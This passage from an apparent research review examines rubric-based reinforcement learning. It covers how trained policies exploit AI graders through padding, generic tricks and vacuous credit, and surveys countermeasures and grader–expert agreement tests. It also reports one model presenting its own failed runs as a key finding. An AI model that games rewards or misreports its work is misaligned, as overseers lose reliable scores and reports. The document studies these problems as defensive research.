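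People who hold the stall view can point out that exploitation appeared with every non-reasoning grader Liu and colleagues tried, and that rubrics didn't stop it. Omissions from the rubric may be the more serious problem for the widening view, because more accurate grading can't fix them. A developer has to notice them, which in these experiments took either a judgment made without the rubric or someone reading the answers. Noticing omissions is feasible for medical advice but much harder for research plans.

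Those who expect the range of trainable tasks to keep widening can reply that the stronger grader cut the final exploitation rate in medicine from 65% to about 20%, and that even with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward and the HealthBench scores ended higher than they started. GPT-4o-mini was already old and cheap when Scale AI's researchers used it, so its failures are weak evidence about the graders that a leading developer would choose. The main fault the researchers found in the rubrics was that they gave too little weight to errors and padding, which developers can now check for.

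The policies in the training experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and it isn't obvious which view this favours. Exploitation grew at about the same rate in all three sizes of policy that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, but other results suggest that stronger policies could exploit more. In Wang and colleagues' study, the layout bias spread slowly, apparently because Qwen3-4B could produce the layout only 66% of the time even when asked, a difficulty a more capable model would not have. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers' reports on recent frontier models still describe reward hacking.

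When frontier developers train their best model, they also can't use a grader far more capable than the policy, which was the most favourable condition in the Scale AI study. But they can replace the grader and revise the rubrics as the policy improves, whereas all of these training experiments kept both fixed throughout.

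## Experiments with better graders, added checks and changing rubrics

Researchers have tried to make rubric training harder to exploit by changing the grader, the rubric or both, and by adding checks that don't depend on a grader's judgment. Some of these changes target grader errors and others target gaps in the rubric, and fixing one problem can leave the other in place. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy trained with a stronger grader still wrote worse answers overall.

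### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well organized", and a policy can learn to satisfy them with the same trick in every answer, such as opening with a tidy list. *Rubric Dropout*, which Scale AI's researchers and others published in August 2026, makes such tricks earn reward less reliably. At each training step, the researchers leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They use the same shortened rubric for all 16 answers to a prompt, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. The grader still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra grading.

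They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference grader, both scored answers to held-out prompts. The proxy–gold gap is the training grader's score minus the reference grader's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts but the reference grader rejects.

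Without dropout, the reference grader's medical score for the largest policy peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The table compares this policy with one trained on half of each rubric at a time. Figures are percentages, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peak.

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
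|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks hardly differ, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. It is more useful to developers who can't afford a reference grader and may train for too long.

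The size of the benefit is also uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. Late scores were higher with dropout in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, which suggests a real effect. But when the researchers repeated the medical run with dropout for the 4-billion-parameter policy, the late score was 23.1, compared with 26.2 the first time and 23.2 without dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropping too many criteria also hurts. At a 60% dropout rate, the medical score was lower than with the full rubric.

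*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers currently differ. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical test, a simplified version of this method scored 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. The researchers who ran the test suspect that the method concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to game.

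### Requiring evidence before giving credit

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) addresses the false credits. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model being trained says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit, meaning credit for information or an action entirely missing from the answer.

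One experiment tested how much graders depend on the required content, using 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that satisfied the criterion from one copy of each answer and only generic statements from another. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers without the required content, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. With only generic statements removed, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some of the retained credit may be deserved if GPT-5.5's deletions were incomplete, but the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to one old grader.

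*MetaRubric* has the grader give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion and uses the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage measures whether it contains the required information, and support measures whether the available evidence backs it up. In the deposit example, an answer that says "promptly" should score zero on coverage for the legal deadline. An answer that gives the wrong deadline would pass on coverage but fail on satisfaction.

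The same grader could still make the same mistake three times. On most tasks, Fan and Yoon therefore add a reward from a small reader model, which answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. If a question asks about a deadline that the policy's answer leaves out, the reader can't find it there. The questions come from reference answers and existing annotations, so this check works best where experts have already produced much of that material.

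*MetaRubric* also rewrites vague criteria between stages of training. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the change brings the grader's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on answers set aside for this purpose, and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers. The middle column gives the best result from three other versions of the reinforcement-learning update.

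| Policy | Standard GRPO | Best other update method | *MetaRubric* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The gains are 6 to 20 points over standard GRPO and 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best alternative. Each result comes from one run. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest prompts, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 1.2 points lower without the evidence checks and 3.2 points lower with the rubric's wording and weights frozen.

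Vacuous credit is probably one of the easier faults to eliminate, since a competent reader can see whether a text contains a piece of information. Better graders should make fewer such mistakes even without special methods.

Fan and Yoon's final rubric worked less well than the original when they used it to train a new policy from the start. The new policy scored 9.0 on the HealthBench test, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric and 13.0 for the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that a rubric works best when it matches the errors the policy is currently making. If so, developers would have to keep revising rubrics during every training run, which is practical only if models can do most of the revision.

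### Rubrics that change with the policy

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* and *EvoLM* (2026), a fuller account of the same work, train a model to write rubrics. For each question, it writes criteria that a small frozen grader uses to compare two of the policy's answers. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the grader picks the answer already labelled as better and 0 otherwise. The method needs no human labels or stronger model, and the researchers report that it can produce an effective training signal with a grader of only 0.6 billion parameters.

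Such a small grader can be enough because a trained rubric writer produces criteria that leave it less to judge. Across 100 test prompts, 21.9% of an untrained rubric writer's criteria were mere labels, such as "accuracy", compared with 0.3% of a trained one's. The share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a prompt about finding the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained writer's rubric puts 80% of its weight on whether the answer gives an area of 144, so the grader only has to compare two numbers.

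The model that writes the rubric now does the difficult part of the judgment, because it has to solve the problem first. If it writes down the wrong area, even a perfect grader will reward wrong answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found a similar but weaker shift towards specific criteria. Midway through training, its rubric for the same rectangle problem also listed the equations an answer should derive, which lets the grader give partial credit. Like the prompt rewriting in *QUBRIC*, this approach suits questions whose good answers contain identifiable facts or steps. It helps less with novels, because nobody can write down an expected value for one.

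Making criteria more specific also doesn't reveal what a rubric has left out. OnlineRubrics is a method meant to find these omissions. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses it as a comparison, a strong outside model compares pairs of the policy's answers at every training step and adds criteria that describe the differences. This could catch padding soon after it appears, if the outside model treats padding as a fault. Developers of the strongest models, however, have no stronger outside model to use for this.

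*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating rubrics and policies together can cause feedback loops and make the criteria drift. For example, if new criteria come from the policy's highest-scoring answers and those answers are getting longer, the rubric may start to require length. *SkillCoach* (2026), which writes rubrics for AI agents, tests revisions to guard against bad ones. It uses ten recorded attempts to propose a change and up to five hidden attempts to test it. A program accepts the change only if scores on the hidden attempts improve by a set amount. This test is easier to set up for agent tasks that come with a reference solution and an automatic check than for essays.

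The best evidence from human judges for changing rubrics comes from fiction. Motwani and colleagues added criteria as their 4-billion-parameter model improved. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of outputs from the trained and original models. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. So training with model-written criteria and a model as grader can improve stories by people's standards too, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the rubric.

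### Learning criteria from expert writing

Model-written criteria may leave out qualities that models don't recognize. In September 2026, researchers at Meta proposed taking the standard from published expert writing instead (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*). They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of a set of computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and grader. The grader chose the model's section over the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and grader. When the graders used rubrics generated with GPT-5.6's help, the model's section scored higher every time.

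These rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. Human authors lost points for details they had deliberately left out, while models gained points by summarizing the whole paper in every section. Training on such a rubric would make a model's writing worse even if the grader applied it correctly.

To fix this, the Meta researchers revise the instructions for writing rubrics. A model receives the current instructions and cases where the resulting rubrics rank model text above expert text. It then writes a new version meant to widen the experts' lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". After revisions based on eight papers, expert text went from 4.2 points behind a Meta model's text to 2.8 points ahead on five other papers. The revised rubrics reward including what belongs in a section and leaving out the rest.

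They then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, revised the rubrics to expose the trained policy's remaining faults, and trained again. The table gives scores from GPT-5.6, which was not used in the training, on a scale where the expert originals score 10.

| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
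| After training on the first and second rubrics | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised the score on the rubrics it used, but it introduced faults that the second rubrics detected. A second round corrected those faults. The third rubrics weren't used in training, so the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on them is the fairest of these measures of progress. Even these rubrics don't reliably favour experts, though. On the second set, eight of the ten models tested, including Qwen3.5-27B before any training, scored above the human authors.

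The human check was small. In blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy's version to the original model's in 16 of 18 cases. They also preferred its story continuations in 19 of 20. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) notes that these 38 judgments are the evidence behind one of the researchers' claims to have "solved" the problem of low-quality AI prose. Margins this large are very unlikely to be luck. However, the researchers were judging their own method and compared the trained policy only with the original model, so the result doesn't show whether the policy writes as well as an expert.

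The method did much less for Wikipedia articles, raising the score from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li, Jin and colleagues partly blame the training grader. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B was too weak to use the expert-aligned rubrics and still scored model-written stories and articles above the experts' versions. A tiny grader may therefore be enough to check whether an answer gives an area of 144, but judging prose takes a much stronger one.

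This approach still depends on experts, but it uses work they have already published, which costs far less than hiring them to write rubrics. The supply of useful comparisons could still run out, because models have less to learn from them as they approach the best published work in a field. GPT-5.6 trailed the best human papers by 1.39 points but the weakest by only 0.37.

The method also assumes that the expert's version is better, which isn't always true. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers rated AI-written research proposals about one point higher than human-written ones, but human reviewers scored both at about 3.5. Revising a rubric until the human proposals scored higher would have replaced a bias toward AI-written proposals with a bias toward human-written ones.

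### Critics that look for a checkable error

*RLAC* (2025) reduces the grader's role by training two models against each other. One writes an answer, such as a short biography, and the other, called the critic, picks out a claim it expects to be wrong. An external tool then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is right, the scores are reversed.

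Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 with the critic. In programming, the critic proposes a test that it predicts the program will fail. Average scores across the coding benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that ran about 40 times as many tests.

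The critic has to keep learning. A 4-billion-parameter writer trained with a frozen critic reached about the same share of correct facts as one trained with a learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but it did so by stating fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the writer trained with a learning critic gave 21.6. The external check matters even more. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy ended slightly lower than before training.

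This method largely removes grader error where a reliable tool exists, because a persuasive answer doesn't change what the tool finds. But it is limited to what tools can check. A critic could find a nonexistent case in a legal memo and a database could confirm the mistake, but no database can confirm that the memo's argument is weak, or that an accurate biography misses what was important about a person's life.

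### Comparing answers with fixed references

For qualities that no tool can check, some researchers try to make the grader's verdicts steadier by having it compare answers instead of scoring them. *Tournament Style RL* collects a small set of reference answers before training and ranks them by quality. The grader compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. With five references, an answer that beats three gets a reward of 0.6, and one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.2. Across four subjective tasks and two models, the method produced better results than existing approaches, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred the method's.

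Because the references stay the same, scores from different points in training are comparable. But once the policy beats every reference, all its answers earn 1 and it has nothing left to learn from. Developers then need better references, which for the strongest models may have to come from experts. *ArenaRL* (2026) avoids this ceiling by ranking the policy's answers against each other:

reward = 1 − rank / (number of answers − 1)

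The best answer has rank 0 and earns a reward of 1, and the worst earns 0. Rewards always differ, even among equally good or equally bad answers, so this method can amplify meaningless preferences.

Neither kind of comparison corrects a bias that affects every verdict. In Meta's tests, graders that compared sections directly still preferred the models' sections to the experts'. If a developer used expert papers as the references, a policy could win most of its comparisons without writing as well as the experts.

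### Handing parts of the grading to ordinary programs

Many rubrics mix criteria that require judgment with criteria that software can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs for the checkable criteria and a model for the rest. It also shows the model only the material it needs for each criterion, which gives the policy fewer ways to influence the verdict. In the deposit example, a program could check that the answer gives the correct number of days, and the grader would judge only whether the advice is clear.

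*Aligning Autoresearch* reports an experiment on coding assistants in which running code selected better training conversations than having a model compare the code with a correct solution. The researchers generated practice conversations and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 21.0 on three coding tests before training and 34.0 after training on conversations selected by running the code. When the model comparison was used instead, the average after training was 25.0. On one of the tests, a set of competitive programming problems, that policy did worse than before training.

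Programs can also catch side effects of rubric training. In Meta's story experiment, training increased the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The researchers added a program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with those of the human text. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed the same. This program guards against one kind of damage, but matching an author's sentence lengths doesn't make a story good, so a rubric still has to supply most of the reward.

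Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) argue in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that programs have mostly tested narrow, superficial requirements and that realistic tasks need rubrics curated by experts. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert data and would benefit if developers agreed. Their argument is stronger for writing than for tasks that leave a record a program can check. Companies already use ordinary software to grade AI agents, according to The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents*. A program can check a booking system to see whether an agent reserved the right flight, so developers can make some new kinds of office work trainable without waiting for better graders.

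## How closely AI graders agree with experts

When no program can check a piece of work, developers usually test an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with experts'. Agreement varies greatly by task. When checking medical answers against single criteria, good graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but many graders do no better than chance when choosing between research proposals.

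### Measures of agreement and the limit that experts set

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often a grader picks the same answer out of two as an expert did. Guessing gives 50%. For rubrics, researchers more often use per-criterion agreement, the share of criteria on which the grader and expert give the same verdict, "met" or "not met". A careless grader can score high on this measure. If answers meet 90% of the criteria, a grader that marks everything as met will agree with a perfect expert 90% of the time.

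The F1 score is harder to inflate this way. For one kind of verdict, such as "unsound", it is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, had models sort 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, 641 of them sound and 458 unsound. The open model Llama-3.3-70B approved almost everything and was right 59% of the time. Its macro-F1 was only 39 out of 100, because it caught just 2% of the unsound proposals.

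For scores on a scale, researchers use correlation. Disagreement among experts limits all these measures. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Then

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

If experts agree 77% of the time, p is about 0.87, so a perfect grader would match an expert's label 87% of the time. If they agree 53% of the time, p is about 0.62, and a perfect grader would match only 62% of the time. A grader that is better than the experts can therefore exceed the rate at which they agree with each other, but noisy labels make it hard to tell an excellent grader from a poor one. The formula assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If they share a mistaken belief, a grader can match their labels perfectly and still be wrong.

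### TASTE: choosing between safety research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship program and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. They then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45. Opus 4.6 wrote new proposals, and the test used three for each question.

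Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rating their own confidence. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so one pair's scores can serve as a check on the other's. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two answers to the same question matched the other pair's preferences.

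| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

When working alone, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't help overall. Agreement rose only among those who were strongly confident afterwards, to 68%, though that figure rests on only about 60 comparisons. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so the conversations seem to have added something that averaging could not.

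For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They allowed pairs from different questions and let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they drew one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair. The higher score went to the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, and 70% without the few proposals that recur most often. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with their tastes.

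None of the 19 models came close to 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from guessing. Small changes to the set-up also affected the scores. Claude Opus 5 got 51% when told to predict the researchers' preferences and 62% when asked for its own. Kimi K3 reached 66% when shown examples of the researchers' judgments. The order of the models therefore means little, but the gap between models and researchers remained in every version.

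### Why the models missed

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers much less often when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. On those 18 pairs it agreed 31% of the time, compared with 82% for other researchers. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it agreed 69% of the time, close to the 76% for other researchers.

Baig and colleagues attribute much of this to the models judging proposals by how well they answered the question, even though the instructions told them not to focus on that. This was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. But Fable 5 still reached only 47% on those pairs, and its accuracy on the other 74 pairs fell from 69% to 61%.

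Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and they cite the 69% as a reason. The 31% matters more for training, because methods such as GRPO compare several answers to the same prompt. Being able to tell a good proposal on one topic from a bad one on another is of little use for that. But 18 pairs are too few to show that Fable 5 does worse than chance at comparing proposals on the same topic, let alone how much worse.

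Another result suggests that the models may detect something the researchers value but give it too little weight. When five leading models judged which of two proposals was more novel, their answers correlated moderately with the researchers' overall preferences (0.36 to 0.51). The models' own overall preferences had little correlation with novelty. They correlated more strongly with the models' judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), which correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). If weighting is the main problem, a better rubric could fix part of it without a more capable grader. Consistent with this, Fable 5 scored 60% with the researchers' rubric and 46% without it.

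Critics objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal alone and four more discussing it, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the literature. The evidence partly supports the critics. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, although the other models didn't improve consistently. As for the researchers, Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work, which more time could reduce. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or views of what matters most, and many of those might remain even with an extra hour.

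The comparison is also uneven because only the researchers could talk to each other. The result shows only that the models trailed researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Nobody has tested whether discussion between models would help as much.

Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, including all three versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. A score reliably below chance would mean a model tends to pick what the researchers reject, which would be worse for training than random verdicts. But with 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score in the low or mid 40s.

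### SoundnessBench: spotting flawed experiments

Ho and colleagues measured how well models judge whether a proposal's experiments can test its hypothesis. This should be easier to settle than whether the proposal is important, which is partly a matter of taste. They began with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had scored each paper's soundness. They kept papers on which the reviewers agreed and discarded those with middling scores. They then used a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results.

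Twelve models judged these proposals. With ordinary instructions, they approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound ones and 91.8% of the sound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals but only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones. Developers can therefore choose which kind of mistake they get, but the strict instructions mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its macro-F1 rose from 60 to 69 with the strict instructions.

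The reviewers had read the results and the models had not, but this difference doesn't explain the models' leniency. Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

The experts' verdicts also give a rough idea of how well a person can do. The published percentages imply that the experts matched the conference reviewers on about 80% of the 327 proposals. They rejected about 92% of those the reviewers had scored low and approved 58% of those scored high, an average of 75%. On the same proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 54% and approved 83%, an average of 69%. By this measure the best model trails the experts by only about six points, much less than one might infer from the 74.0% figure. However,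 the experts tend to be too strict, which loses some good ideas, while the model tends to be too lenient and would reward bad ideas if used as a grader in training.

GPT-5.4 can detect experiments that plainly don't fit the hypothesis, but it misses many of the subtler problems that reviewers find. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with such mismatched ones, its approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. A policy that writes competent proposals will rarely make such a gross mistake, so the grader's ability to detect it is least useful for those proposals.

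### Judging research by what happened afterwards

Both tests rely on opinions. TastyBench, an earlier test that Baig and colleagues cite, instead ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gathered citations after publication. It asks models to compare pairs of the papers from a description of each core idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally poorly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the papers' introductions and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, but these sections often reveal how well the idea worked. The poor results are hard to interpret because famous authors and fashionable topics also attract citations, and no human experts took the test.

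Models have done far better when judged by experimental results, which are a better standard. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments for another AI agent to run and report on, and the test measured how much computing the model needed to match the best human expert's score. The expert needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress looks slower when measured by the models' final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

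*TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills. A researcher who can run an experiment, see that it failed and try another doesn't need to guess right the first time, and if the problem has a final score, the result can be checked against it. It is quite possible for models to become excellent at this kind of research while remaining poor at deciding on paper which safety project matters most. Because the first skill doesn't need an AI grader, progress in it would help automate research but only weakly support the view that AI graders will keep widening the range of trainable tasks.

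### Medicine and fiction

In medicine, graders do much better, mainly because they face an easier question. Someone has already decided that an answer should recommend, for example, about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, and the grader only checks whether it does. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong graders' verdicts on medical criteria had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 against experts. Physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, so graders seem to be close to the human level. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different answers and different measures. Even when graders agree closely with experts on the criteria, the rubric may still leave out something important.

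People can agree about the quality of fiction without a list of facts to check. The three annotators who judged Motwani and colleagues' stories were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs. If they always chose one of the two stories, the average agreement between two annotators was about 81%, higher than the 77% researchers reached on *TASTE*'s filtered pairs. The training grader's judgments must have partly matched theirs, since the annotators usually preferred stories from the model it had helped to train. But both sets of stories came from versions of the same small model. Graders look much less reliable when they compare models' writing with experts'. In Meta's tests, they usually preferred the model's section of a paper to the published one.

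### What goes with close agreement, and whether it is rising

Across these tasks, graders come closest to experts when someone has already stated what to look for and the evidence is in the text. Medical criteria usually meet both conditions. Soundness meets the second only partly, because a flaw in the plan may be visible only to someone who knows how such experiments tend to go wrong. A proposal's importance meets neither. Large differences in quality make judging easier for people as well as models. Among strongly confident researchers in *TASTE*, agreement on same-question pairs rose from 68% to 83% when the pairs were limited to those with scores at least two points apart.

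High agreement between experts seems necessary for a good score but not sufficient. *TASTE* filtered its pairs until researchers agreed on them about as often as physicians do on medical criteria, and the models still did poorly. Disagreement among experts therefore can't fully explain the models' low scores, unless the filtering mainly selected for a taste that a few researchers share.

Newer models are not consistently better graders. On medical criteria, the frontier models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored only 3 to 5 points above GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. Judgments of soundness can be scored by averaging the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved, so that guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 scores 70%, up from 52% for GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61%, up from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but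 with the strict instructions the older model is slightly ahead, 64% to 63%.

Increasing model size alone brought little improvement either. Ho and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 35 billion parameters. The larger model approved more of the sound proposals (92.8% against 71.8%) but rejected fewer of the unsound ones (19.2% against 31.0%).

*TASTE* shows no trend. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Claude Opus 5, released nine months later. This is the best evidence for the stall view among these tests, because models improved greatly at other work over the same months. But it is one small test of one kind of judgment, and developers may not have trained their models for it.

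### Why agreement can collapse during training

All these figures come from answers that nobody had optimized against the grader being tested. Suppose a grader judges 90% of ordinary legal memos correctly but only 10% of those that use a certain misleading phrase. If 1% of memos use the phrase, the grader's overall accuracy is 89%, and a developer who checks 100 memos will see about one example of the problem. If training rewards the phrase until 60% of memos use it, accuracy falls to 42%, although the grader hasn't changed and would still score 89% on the original test set. Liu and colleagues also found that a higher score on fixed answers doesn't guarantee a better training grader.

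*TASTE* may show a mild form of this effect. For each question, Opus 4.6 first brainstormed 80 proposals, and graders based on the same model helped narrow them down. The researchers therefore received proposals that an AI grader had already rated highly, and many of the faults it could recognize were probably gone. Opus 4.6 scored 45% on these proposals. Graders might do better on unselected proposals, but training also selects for outputs that the grader rates highly, and this selection gets stronger as training continues.

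To check whether a grader still works, a developer therefore needs experts to judge the policy's latest answers, which takes time. Going by the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, their researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing proposals, or roughly one hour for each pair included in the test.

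## How frontier models perform on work that experts grade

Developers want good graders so they can train models to do better work. Experts can grade that work directly, and in 2026 several groups tested frontier models this way. These tests show how close the models are to professional standards, but not how they reached that level.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly. The test grew out of a trial in February 2026, when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to have AI do parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts a task as completed only if Ho would want to use the result in practice, and every attempt failed. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied part of an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter but got the footnotes badly wrong.

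By October, Epoch had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand, using the criteria it would use for an employee's work.

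*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these criteria on average. They were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Both could have scored well on a careless rubric, such as one that required only a key finding in the report and the relevant data in the chart.

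Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% is further from acceptable than it sounds, because an employer needs work that meets nearly every criterion. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. With a 95% chance on each, it would do so about a third of the time, and with 99%, about four times in five. Real criteria aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues add that the models may be meeting the easier ones. But the calculation shows how the share of acceptable work could stay near zero for a long time while scores improve, then rise quickly. It also shows a weakness of rewards that add up rubric points, since an answer with a fault that makes it unusable can still earn most of the credit.

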